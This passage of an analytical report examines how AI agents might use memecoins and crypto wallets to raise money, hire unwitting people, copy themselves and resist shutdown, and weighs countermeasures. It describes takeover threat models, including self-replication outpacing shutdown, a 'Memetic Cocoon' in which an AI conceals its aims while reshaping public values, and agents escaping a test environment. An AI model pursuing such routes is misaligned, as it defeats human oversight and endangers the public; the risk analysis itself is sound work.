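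The third, automaticity, matters most for recruitment. Someone who wouldn't trust an anonymous program can check that a smart contract holds the money and that its creator can't back out. Marino and Juels expect this to help agents attract collaborators, including sellers of stolen passwords and, in their most extreme example, assassins. Others, such as a company that rents out computers, might help without knowing that their customer is an AI.

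But automatic payment works only when software can verify that the worker has done the job, as it can with Bitcoin mining. For other jobs, the two sides would need to agree on someone to judge the work. RentAHuman's escrow also reassures workers that the money exists, without needing a smart contract.

Marino and Juels also argue that access to cryptocurrency is almost the same thing as the ability to acquire resources. They overlook how hard it is to raise money. A wallet lets an agent hold and spend money but does little to help it get any. In two of the three real incidents they open with, the agent lost money. Lobstar Wilde gave its tokens away, and an attacker got the trading-tips agent AIXBT to send $100,000 in ether.

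### What would the proceeds buy?

The tokens that Lobstar Wilde gave away sold for about $40,000, which is a reasonable guess at what a fairly lucky agent could raise today. The issuers of the TRUMP memecoin took in at least $350 million, which gives an idea of what an agent might get with extraordinary luck or control of a very famous account.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that costs about $1 an hour to run. The other costs in this table are rough assumptions: $20 an hour to rent a machine with eight AI chips, which could run a large model that anyone can download, and $60,000 a year for an employee.

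| | Cost per year | How long $40,000 would last | What $350 million would buy for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on a cheap model | $8,760 | 4.6 years | 40,000 agents |
| One machine with eight chips | $175,000 | 12 weeks | 2,000 machines |
| Ten employees | $600,000 | 24 days | 5,800 employees |

An ordinary success could therefore keep one simple agent running for years but couldn't pay a small team for a month. Even 2,000 machines would be far too few to train a model that rivals those of the leading AI companies, whose largest data centers have hundreds of thousands of chips. Several thousand employees or 40,000 agents could do a lot of harm, but the only memecoin known to have raised enough money to pay for either was named after a US president.

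### Why speculate, when other sources may bring more?

An agent that needs money could also work for it, steal it or ask a wealthy person for it. So far, tokens haven't raised more money than these other methods.

| Source | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Strangers' gift to Lobstar Wilde | $40,000 when the next owner sold it |
| Human backer | Marc Andreessen's grant to Truth Terminal | $50,000 |
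| Human backer | Andon Labs' starting budget for Luna | $100,000 |
| Paid work | An agent that published over 2,000 blog posts | $200 in a week |
| Theft | Agents attacking smart contracts in a test | $4.6 million, none of it real |

The blog figure comes from a LinkedIn post that Qu and colleagues cite. At $1 an hour, a week of computing costs $168, so that agent would have made about $32 in profit. The theft figure comes from a December 2025 experiment by Anthropic, in which agents worked on copies of real blockchains. Real thefts would be harder, since owners fix weaknesses and other thieves look for them too, but a skilled agent could take a large sum without persuading anybody.

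Paid work is becoming a better option for agents. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, a result quoted by Qu and colleagues. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its newest model had reached 41.3%. But better work doesn't guarantee higher earnings. The essay *on the loose* predicts that agents will compete for online work until it pays them barely enough to keep running, and that many will turn to crime because it pays better.

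Human backers may be the most worrying source, because some of them would fund a dangerous agent on purpose. An agent with such a backer wouldn't need to win over a crowd. The same essay's author reports having met people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release swarms of self-supporting agents. Some see this as performance art, and others are convinced that computation can never be unsafe.

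Still, a token can bring in money within hours, requires no customers or identity checks, and gives buyers a reason to advertise it. It would suit an agent that already has people's attention and wants to turn it into money quickly. An agent that starts with nothing would probably do better to look for work or a sponsor.

### A person with many agents

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) compares an agent to the planner in a heist film, who may be the only one who knows the whole plan. In one example, a user gets an agent to help with a bank robbery. The agent hires people to rent a van, drive it somewhere and teach the user to pick locks. In a larger version, the user instructs a team of agents, which hire the workers. A detective who found every worker might still not be able to identify the user.

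The user has to get a model to cooperate, split the project into jobs that reveal nothing about it, find people for each job and combine the results. The first step is probably the easiest. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) cites research in which a few hours of further training removed the safeguards from a downloadable model. Criminals already use unwitting helpers, for example to move stolen money through the helpers' bank accounts. Agents would mainly let one person manage far more of them.

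Under the English law that Krook discusses, a worker who knows nothing of the crime is an "innocent agent", and the person who used them is guilty instead. Krook is more concerned about cases where nobody intended a crime. If a user types "make me lots of money" and an AI agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme by itself, the user, the developer and the workers might all escape conviction.

Keeping workers ignorant also makes a project more likely to fail. Someone who knows only that they should collect a parcel can't tell if it is the wrong one.

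Even a group with plenty of money and willing helpers can fall well short of a catastrophe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and could afford to build its own chemical plant. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 injured thousands of people and killed 13 at the time. It could have killed many more if the group had made fewer technical mistakes. For a group like this, an AI's expert advice would probably be more dangerous than its help with finding recruits.

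Speculation matters least in this threat model because a person has a bank account and can pay workers directly. A token would only be one more way to raise the money.

### Why recruit people at all?

AI does a growing share of computer work, so an agent has less reason to hire programmers or designers. Krook cites Anthropic's report that hackers used its model Claude to attack about thirty organizations in 2025 and succeeded in a few cases. Claude did most of the work, which would otherwise have taken a team. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have jumped since then, which suggests that an agent could now do many other online jobs itself.

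People can still go places, sign contracts and vouch for the agent to others who wouldn't trust a program. Krook points out that a hired person can also use their senses for the agent, for instance by smelling whether food has gone off. Andon Market needed a legal tenant before Luna could manage anything.

The legal standing of human allies may matter most in a bid for power. Some writers on AI takeover expect that AIs would win over these allies with deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment. The allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, giving the AI a base that the authorities would have little reason to inspect.

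This plan needs a few reliable people rather than a crowd. One ally willing to sign for a data center could be more useful than ten thousand token holders, though a large following would make such an ally easier to find.

### An agent that nobody can switch off

*Trustless Autonomy*, by Hu and colleagues, draws on interviews with 13 people who have experience with agents that run on blockchains and related systems. Two of them said that once an agent has a wallet and a social media account, it can use language and finance to mobilize people and capital quickly. The paper describes a loop in which the agent's story attracts money and attention, which then give the agent more to talk about. This loop is close to the central worry about AI and speculative coordination, but the account rests on the opinions of people in the field. Its main example is Truth Terminal, where humans took most of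 the important steps.

The paper is about "self-sovereign" agents, which hold their own keys and act without human intervention. Many of them run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip where the machine's owner can't read the agent's keys or change its program. In Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*, this method gave an agent called TEE_HEE sole control of an X account and the ability to send and receive ether.

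Even if the program is sealed off, the owner of the machine can still turn the machine off, so the agent needs copies on other machines to survive. According to Qu and colleagues, the agent's expected income must at least cover what it spends on computing, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts, and it must create copies faster than people shut them down.

Suppose each copy makes the blog-writing agent's profit of $32 a week, and setting up a new copy costs $320. Each copy can then pay for a new one every ten weeks. If companies shut down a fifth of the copies each week, the total shrinks by about 10% a week. A $40,000 windfall from a token sale could pay for 125 copies at once, but half would be gone after about seven weeks and nearly all within a year. To last longer, the copies would have to earn enough to replace those shut down. At $80 a week, each could pay for a new copy every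 four weeks, and the number would grow.

Spore.fun, an experiment that started in December 2024, tested part of this idea. Each agent launched a token on pump.fun and paid for its computing with the proceeds, according to *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025). An agent whose token reached a valuation of $500,000 could create "children" with slightly altered settings. One that didn't reach that valuation within a set time, such as 14 days, had to shut itself down.

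The original agent had 13 descendants over the next four generations (2, 6, 4 and 1). By May 18, 2025, only the original was still running. Its token had a market capitalization of $1.1 million, and money was no longer its main problem, because its wallet held $114,072, enough to run a cheap model for about 13 years.

The agents also depended on people throughout. Sniper bots bought up the children's tokens the moment they launched, so the developers twice changed how launches worked. X could suspend the agents' accounts, and the developers kept a switch that could stop any agent. One interviewee told Hu and colleagues that most agents today would collapse if they lost access to outside data or models. Xia and colleagues found very few projects in which agents with their own tokens pay for themselves.

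Agents may find it easier to break out of a test environment than to avoid being shut down afterward. *On the loose* describes an incident in which agents, without human approval, broke out of an OpenAI test environment and into the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents didn't copy themselves elsewhere, so OpenAI could still have stopped them by shutting down its own computers.

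Some developers will have a financial reason to solve these problems. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each copy has its own wallet but sends part of its surplus to its developer. The copies can keep running even if the developer loses interest.

### Would a crowd of speculators follow orders?

Token holders could make such an agent harder to stop, because they lose money if somebody shuts it down. But they wouldn't necessarily do what the agent told them, and in some cases people have influenced agents instead. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes how holders of a parent agent's token on Spore.fun voted on the characteristics and purpose of the agent's children. Internet trolls also got an agent to repeat an insult by sending it the same phrase many times.

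One interviewee told Hu and colleagues that cryptocurrency users think of the money they put into an agent as a game token and don't really care if they lose it. People with that attitude are easy to attract, but they have little reason to take risks for the agent. If they hear that police are about to seize its servers, they can sell within seconds.

But the agent might not need most of them to obey. A few large holders could pay for lawyers or lend it computers, and the rest could complain loudly if a hosting company tried to remove it. In 2025, GPT-4o's users got the model back within days of losing it, apparently without instructions from it. The agent would have the most trouble if its token crashed, because people who had sold would no longer have a financial reason to defend it.

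### The Memetic Cocoon

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a forum post, describes an AI that can't seize power directly, or that expects humans to shut it down if it tries. Instead, the AI gradually changes what people value until society relaxes the limits on AI. The post argues that whether an AI counts as aligned depends on the values of the society around it. An AI that could change those values could get people to rewrite the rules, so it wouldn't have to break them.

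The AI first presents itself as almost divine to people who readily adopt new beliefs. The post estimates that they make up 25–30% of the public but cites no source. The AI tells more skeptical people about a partnership that brings economic renewal, and tells the powerful that it will win anyway, so they may as well join. As the movement grows, companies and politicians find it useful, and their support makes the movement respectable. Eventually, too many people have a stake in the AI for anyone to shut it down easily.

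The post presents this scenario as highly speculative and dependent on two conditions. AI would have to spend a long time able to sway whole populations but unable to seize infrastructure. The most capable AI would also have to be confined to a few data centers, so that it had no real rivals.

Neither condition fits late 2026 well. The evaluation group METR reported in November that the length of software tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, and several companies have models of similar ability. A strict international limit on training could hold AI at an intermediate level for years, as one reply to the post suggests. But many developers could then afford to build models up to that limit, so the AI would have plenty of rivals.

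Another reply is that the threat could arise without a scheming AI. A company could use its model to win public support, or a model trained to please people could gradually start doing so without any plan. This seems more plausible than the original scenario because it doesn't require an AI to hide its intentions for years.

A token could help such a movement at the start by giving people who don't share its beliefs a reason to spread them. But it would also tie the movement's reputation to a price that would probably crash, and attract the scrutiny the AI was trying to avoid. For a plan that takes years, the kind of devotion GPT-4o's users showed would be far more valuable than a rush of buyers.

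### How many of the steps have agents taken?

This table compares the main steps in the four threat models with what agents have done so far.

| Step | Who needs it | Status | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend money without a human's signature | Fundraising agent, unstoppable agent | Shown | Lobstar Wilde sent its tokens by itself |
| Seek money unprompted | Fundraising agent | Partly shown | Alibaba's agent mined cryptocurrency |
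| Raise tens of thousands of dollars with a token | Fundraising agent, unstoppable agent | Partly shown | Strangers launched LOBSTAR, and people kept Spore.fun going |
| Hire people for simple jobs | Fundraising agent, person with many agents | Partly shown | Agents can post jobs on RentAHuman, but few places get filled |
| Direct skilled people for months | Fundraising agent, person with many agents | Not shown | Luna and Mona relied on human partners |
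| Combine unwitting workers' jobs into a harmful project | Person with many agents | Not shown | No known case with an agent in charge |
| Cover its own running costs | Fundraising agent, unstoppable agent | Partly shown | One Spore.fun agent was still running after nearly five months |
| Copy itself faster than people can shut it down | Unstoppable agent | Not shown | Spore.fun's descendants all died out |
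| Gain supporters who defend it | Unstoppable agent, Memetic Cocoon | Partly shown | Users campaigned for GPT-4o |
| Win over institutions | Memetic Cocoon | Not shown | No known case |
| Turn money and helpers into a catastrophe | All four | Not shown | No known case |

If a plan had five uncertain steps and each had an even chance of success, the whole plan would work about 3% of the time. In 22 independent attempts, at least one would more likely than not succeed, and agents can make thousands. A more capable model would also probably do better at nearly all of the steps, so their chances of success aren't independent.

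The final step gets the least attention, although it determines whether the result is a crime or a catastrophe. Marino and Juels list things an agent could buy with cryptocurrency, including stolen passwords, weapons and computing power for training other AIs. Human criminals can already buy most of these, often with far more money than any agent has had. The extra danger would have to come mainly from the AI's own abilities, such as expert knowledge or skill at hacking.

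A person with many of today's agents could attempt a serious crime, but would need some luck, mostly in finding workers who do the job properly and don't ask questions. A sponsor could release a small self-supporting agent today, and with luck it might survive for months. A misaligned agent could probably raise tens of thousands of dollars if its token caught on. To secretly run a large organization, it would have to manage people about as well as a good human executive, which no agent has yet shown it can do.

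An agent would probably need superhuman hacking skill to stay ahead of a determined worldwide effort to remove it, because the defenders would have AI models of their own and much more money. The Memetic Cocoon would require the most capability, because an AI would have to match history's most successful political leaders in changing what whole nations believe, while concealing its aims from the people who run it. Those leaders acted openly and had large organizations behind them.

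## What would slow or stop it?

An agent trying to raise money and recruit people through a token depends on social media platforms, exchanges and hiring sites. Any of them can refuse to serve it, and it may need all of them. But a token's price can rise and collapse within hours, while most interventions take days or months.

### Finding the accounts

X asks people who run automated accounts to label them. Honest operators may comply, but a label could make a token more attractive. Much of Truth Terminal's appeal came from the belief that it was an AI, so a label would have helped promote it.

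Suspending accounts is a stronger measure, but its record is mixed. In June 2025, X suspended the accounts of pump.fun, one of its founders and ElizaOS. Pump.fun kept running and held its $600 million token sale the next month. X had more success in January 2026, when it cut off apps that rewarded users for posting. Kaito, the best known, closed its rewards program. Those apps had relied on X's data feed, but an agent that uses the site through a web browser doesn't need that feed.

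Platforms also have to find AI-run accounts before they can act against them. In an experiment that became public in April 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used such accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit debating forum over several months. Reddit said it had detected many of the accounts, but the researchers reported that no forum users had voiced suspicion that AI wrote the comments.

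Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many people when most accounts are human. Suppose language models run 5% of 100,000 accounts that discuss tokens. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of humans would flag 4,500 AI accounts and 1,900 people. If the platform suspended them all, about 30% of the suspended users would be human.

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required AI companies to mark generated text so that software can recognize it, with a grace period until December 2 for systems already on the market. But a mark is hard to hide in a ten-word comment, and someone running a downloaded model can leave it out.

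### Following the money

Pump.fun can hide a token on its website, but traders can still reach the token's pool through other sites. The company has more power over the pools. It has changed its fees and graduation rules several times, so it could presumably also limit how quickly creators collect their fees.

Exchanges that swap tokens for dollars usually have to identify their customers. Marino and Juels consider these exchanges one of the few places where authorities can exert control. An agent could still look for an exchange with lax checks or one in a country without such rules. It could also spend cryptocurrency directly, but that would limit whom it could hire, since nearly all the bounties in the first study of RentAHuman were priced in dollars or euros.

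Many agents also use stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer of a stablecoin can often freeze it in anyone's wallet. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promoted a memecoin called LIBRA on February 14, 2025. Its market capitalization passed $4 billion and then collapsed within hours. On May 28, 103 days after the launch, Circle followed a US court order and froze about $57.6 million of its stablecoin, USDC, in wallets linked to LIBRA. Until then, the wallets' owners could have swapped the USDC for something Circle couldn't freeze. A judge lifted the freeze in August.

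But an agent might keep its savings in bitcoin, which no company can freeze if the agent holds the wallet's keys. The same is true of SOL, which buyers on pump.fun pay with. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute gave 36 language models open-ended decisions about money. The models chose stablecoins for 53% of payments, but bitcoin for 79% of decisions about long-term savings.

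Some blockchains are easier to control than their reputation suggests. In May 2025, thieves took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the blockchain Sui. The same day, the operators of the computers that approve Sui's transactions blocked about $160 million of it. Sui had only about a hundred operators, and getting Bitcoin's miners to agree would be much harder.

Stopping the agent may be easier than seizing its money. Wu notes that a failure at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 took Coinbase, Robinhood and other trading platforms offline within minutes, while the blockchains kept running. A cloud company could stop an agent just as quickly by cutting it off, and so could the company that supplies its model. Neither could do much about an agent running a downloaded model on its backer's own computers.

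### Checking who is hiring

A hiring site could require employers to prove their identity before they post a job. An agent would then need a human partner, a stolen identity or a worker willing to pass the check for it. Some of the bounties on RentAHuman in February already asked for help getting around login checks. On ordinary hiring sites, as Krook points out, an agent needs a user's card or login details to hire anyone. This provides some protection, because those details can lead investigators to a person.

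Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has also required companies to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. This would cover an agent like Mona when it interviews someone in Stockholm. The Act has stricter rules for AI that selects workers or assigns them tasks based on their behavior, including a duty to tell the people affected. These rules will not apply until December 2, 2027, after a postponement described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). A narrower California law, in force since 2019, bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

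Disclosing that an employer is an AI probably won't deter many workers by itself. RentAHuman received tens of thousands of applications in its first weeks, although its name and advertising made its purpose clear. But disclosure does give workers a reason to ask who is behind the AI.

### What the law covers

US securities law mostly doesn't cover memecoins. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in the February 2025 *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* that a typical memecoin is not a security, so sellers don't have to register it and securities law doesn't protect its buyers. The staff also considered whether memecoins are sold as investment contracts, in which people put money into a venture and expect to profit from someone else's work. They thought that promoting a coin on social media and getting it listed on exchanges was unlikely to count as such work.

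That statement had no legal force, and in March 2026 the commission replaced it with a formal interpretation. *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (SEC and CFTC, 2026) classes memecoins as "digital collectibles" and again concludes that they are not securities in themselves. A token can still fall under securities law if its issuer promises work that buyers could expect to profit from. The rules for securities might therefore apply to an agent that tells buyers it will build a product for their benefit, but not to the more worrying kind of agent, which sells a memecoin as a joke and keeps the money for its own plans.

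Fraud is illegal whether or not a token is a security. LexBlog cites federal wire fraud prosecutions and cases brought by New York's attorney general under the state's Martin Act. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) said in March that some tokens that aren't securities could count as commodities. It can punish fraud and manipulation in commodity markets, but it doesn't routinely supervise the direct buying and selling of tokens. *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities*, by the lawyers Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025), described the question of who would oversee memecoins as open.

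Congress has not settled the rules for cryptocurrency markets. The CLARITY Act, which would set them, failed a procedural vote in the Senate on September 15, according to *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (PYMNTS, 2026). Banks and exchanges then turned to the SEC and CFTC for answers, according to *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (PYMNTS, 2026). The bill had still not passed by mid-November, when *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) considered its chances of passing before January.

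The EU is stricter. Under its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, only a legal person, such as a company, may offer a token like a memecoin to the public for money. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't lawfully do this by itself. For offers worth more than €1 million over a year, the seller usually must also publish a document describing the token and send it to regulators at least 20 working days beforehand. The regulation also bans market manipulation on trading platforms. A seller who obeyed these rules couldn't carry out a surprise launch like LAPTOP's, but an anonymous agent can ignore them, and regulators would struggle to find anyone to fine.

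### Who is guilty when the workers don't know the plan?

English law has long dealt with people who use unwitting others to commit crimes. Krook retells a sixteenth-century case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The man was guilty of murder even though he hadn't given the child the apple himself. His wife, who didn't know about the poison, was not guilty. A user who orders a crime through an agent and unwitting workers is in the husband's position.

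A worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking questions may also be guilty. If the user stays anonymous, the worker might be the only person the police can identify, and Krook expects this would give the police a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible.

Krook considers five scenarios, each with four possible culprits: the user, the agent, its developer and the worker. Of these 20 combinations, that party is clearly guilty in one, guilty under certain conditions in ten and not guilty in nine. Five of those nine are the agent itself, which the law can't convict, and the other four don't leave a crime unpunished if someone else involved is guilty. The serious gap is in crimes that the user never wanted, such as a pyramid scheme run by a misaligned agent, because only a worker who knew about the scheme could be guilty.

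In some related cases, the gap is wider than Krook suggests. If a user orders one crime and the agent commits a worse one of the same kind, Krook argues that the user is guilty of the worse crime if they foresaw it might happen. That was the rule until 2016, when the UK Supreme Court decided in *R v Jogee* that foresight is only evidence of intent. A prosecutor now has to persuade the jury that the user intended to help with the worse crime.

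Krook suggests several reforms. One would treat an agent like a dangerous animal, whose keeper is liable for the harm it does even if the keeper wasn't careless. This would make users more careful about giving an agent a wallet and a vague instruction to make money. Krook admits that the rule might not cover an agent that had never misbehaved before. Another reform would judge a developer by its systems and policies, so that prosecutors wouldn't need to find an employee who intended the harm.

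Krook would also make workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. This seems less fair, because a person paid $25 to collect a parcel knows far less about the agent than its user or developer does. Punishing the agent would achieve little, since its user could open a new chat.

### Safeguards for agents with wallets

Marino and Juels propose testing agents before release for any tendency to create fraudulent contracts, hide their transactions or trade on criminal markets. They would also test whether agents without payment tools can learn to use a blockchain by themselves. The second test is becoming less informative, because a capable coding agent can probably do this already. It would be more useful to tell an agent to make money, leave the method open and see what it does. Even then, a model might behave better in a test than in real use, and anyone who downloads it can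 train it to behave differently.

Spending limits are more promising, since a wallet's software can enforce them whatever the model decides. If Lobstar Wilde's wallet had required a human's signature for any transfer above $1,000, the stranger who told it a sad story and asked for 4 SOL could have received that amount, but not the agent's entire holding. But an agent's owner has to choose to set a limit, so limits mainly protect careful owners from mistakes and scams.

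Some agents already have softer checks. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) describes how ElizaOS can score a proposed trade for risk and block it if the score is too low. The score depends partly on the token's past performance, which wash trading can distort, and the operator can change the threshold.

An off-switch in a smart contract would let someone stop an agent's pyramid scheme from taking more money, but an agent intending fraud would leave it out. Agents that launch tokens on pump.fun don't write their own contracts, so the platform would have to build in the switch. Whoever controlled the switch could also trap buyers' money by halting trading, which would make the switch a tempting target for thieves.

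Marino and Juels also want exchanges and wallet companies to adapt their fraud detection to look for signs of agents. Speed and regularity would not be enough to identify an agent, because simple trading bots have both. There are also far too many launches for people to review, about 2,280 an hour on pump.fun in Gafarov's data from September. But only about 67 tokens an hour graduated, and few of the others raised enough to matter. A team of investigators, helped by software, could look at all the tokens that graduated.

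Marino and Juels's last proposal is for stablecoin issuers and similar companies to require proof of human approval, such as a face scan, for unusual payments. They worry that agents would trick people into approving without looking. An agent could also hire somebody to do the scan.

### The cost of heavy limits

Most payments by agents don't involve memecoins or crime. Agents can manage savings or trade around the clock so that others always have someone to trade with, and Wu thinks they could bring financial services to people who lack them. Romandini and colleagues add that agents can help people who don't understand blockchains use them safely. Marino and Juels describe a payment standard that lets websites charge agents directly, for example for data.

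Requiring a human to approve every payment would make many of these uses pointless. If an agent buys data one cent at a time, and a person earning $20 an hour spends 30 seconds approving each purchase, each approval costs about 17 cents. A daily spending limit would prevent most large losses without this cost. Krook makes a similar objection to human review in general, because groups of agents may take hundreds of small steps and it is often unclear beforehand which ones matter.

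Strict rules also mainly constrain people who obey them. Wu notes that regulators can already hold a company responsible for its agent, but they struggle when an anonymous developer runs one on computers spread across many countries. Banning agents from holding money would stop the company but barely affect the anonymous developer. There is a stronger case for limiting only large, sudden flows of money from newly launched tokens, because few legitimate agents need such flows.

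### Hours against months

The fastest interventions took minutes and the slowest took months.

| What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|
| LAPTOP reached a valuation of nearly $144 billion | Within 2 minutes of launch |
| Kimchi's token lost almost all its value | A little over 3 hours after its peak |
| The SEC's chair corrected a false post from the agency's hijacked X account in January 2024 | About 15 minutes |
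| Sui's operators blocked stolen money | Same day |
| Pump.fun shut down livestreaming after dangerous stunts | Weeks |
| Circle froze money linked to LIBRA | 103 days |

Nobody could have investigated LAPTOP or Kimchi's token in time to protect the first buyers. Only rules already built into the software take effect that quickly. Pump.fun could, for instance, hold each creator's fees for a week before paying them out. Honest creators would lose little, and investigators would have time to look into the few tokens that earned a lot. Creators could still sell tokens they had bought through hidden wallets, so a delay would hold back only part of the money.

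Slower measures can still work against the most dangerous plans, because these take time to carry out. A freeze as slow as the one on LIBRA would come too late to stop an agent with $40,000, since that much would pay ten employees for less than a month. But an agent that raised $350 million and spent it evenly on staff over a year would still have about 72% of it after 103 days. It would also have thousands of employees who could talk to the police, and most of them would expect wages in ordinary money, which has to pass through a bank.
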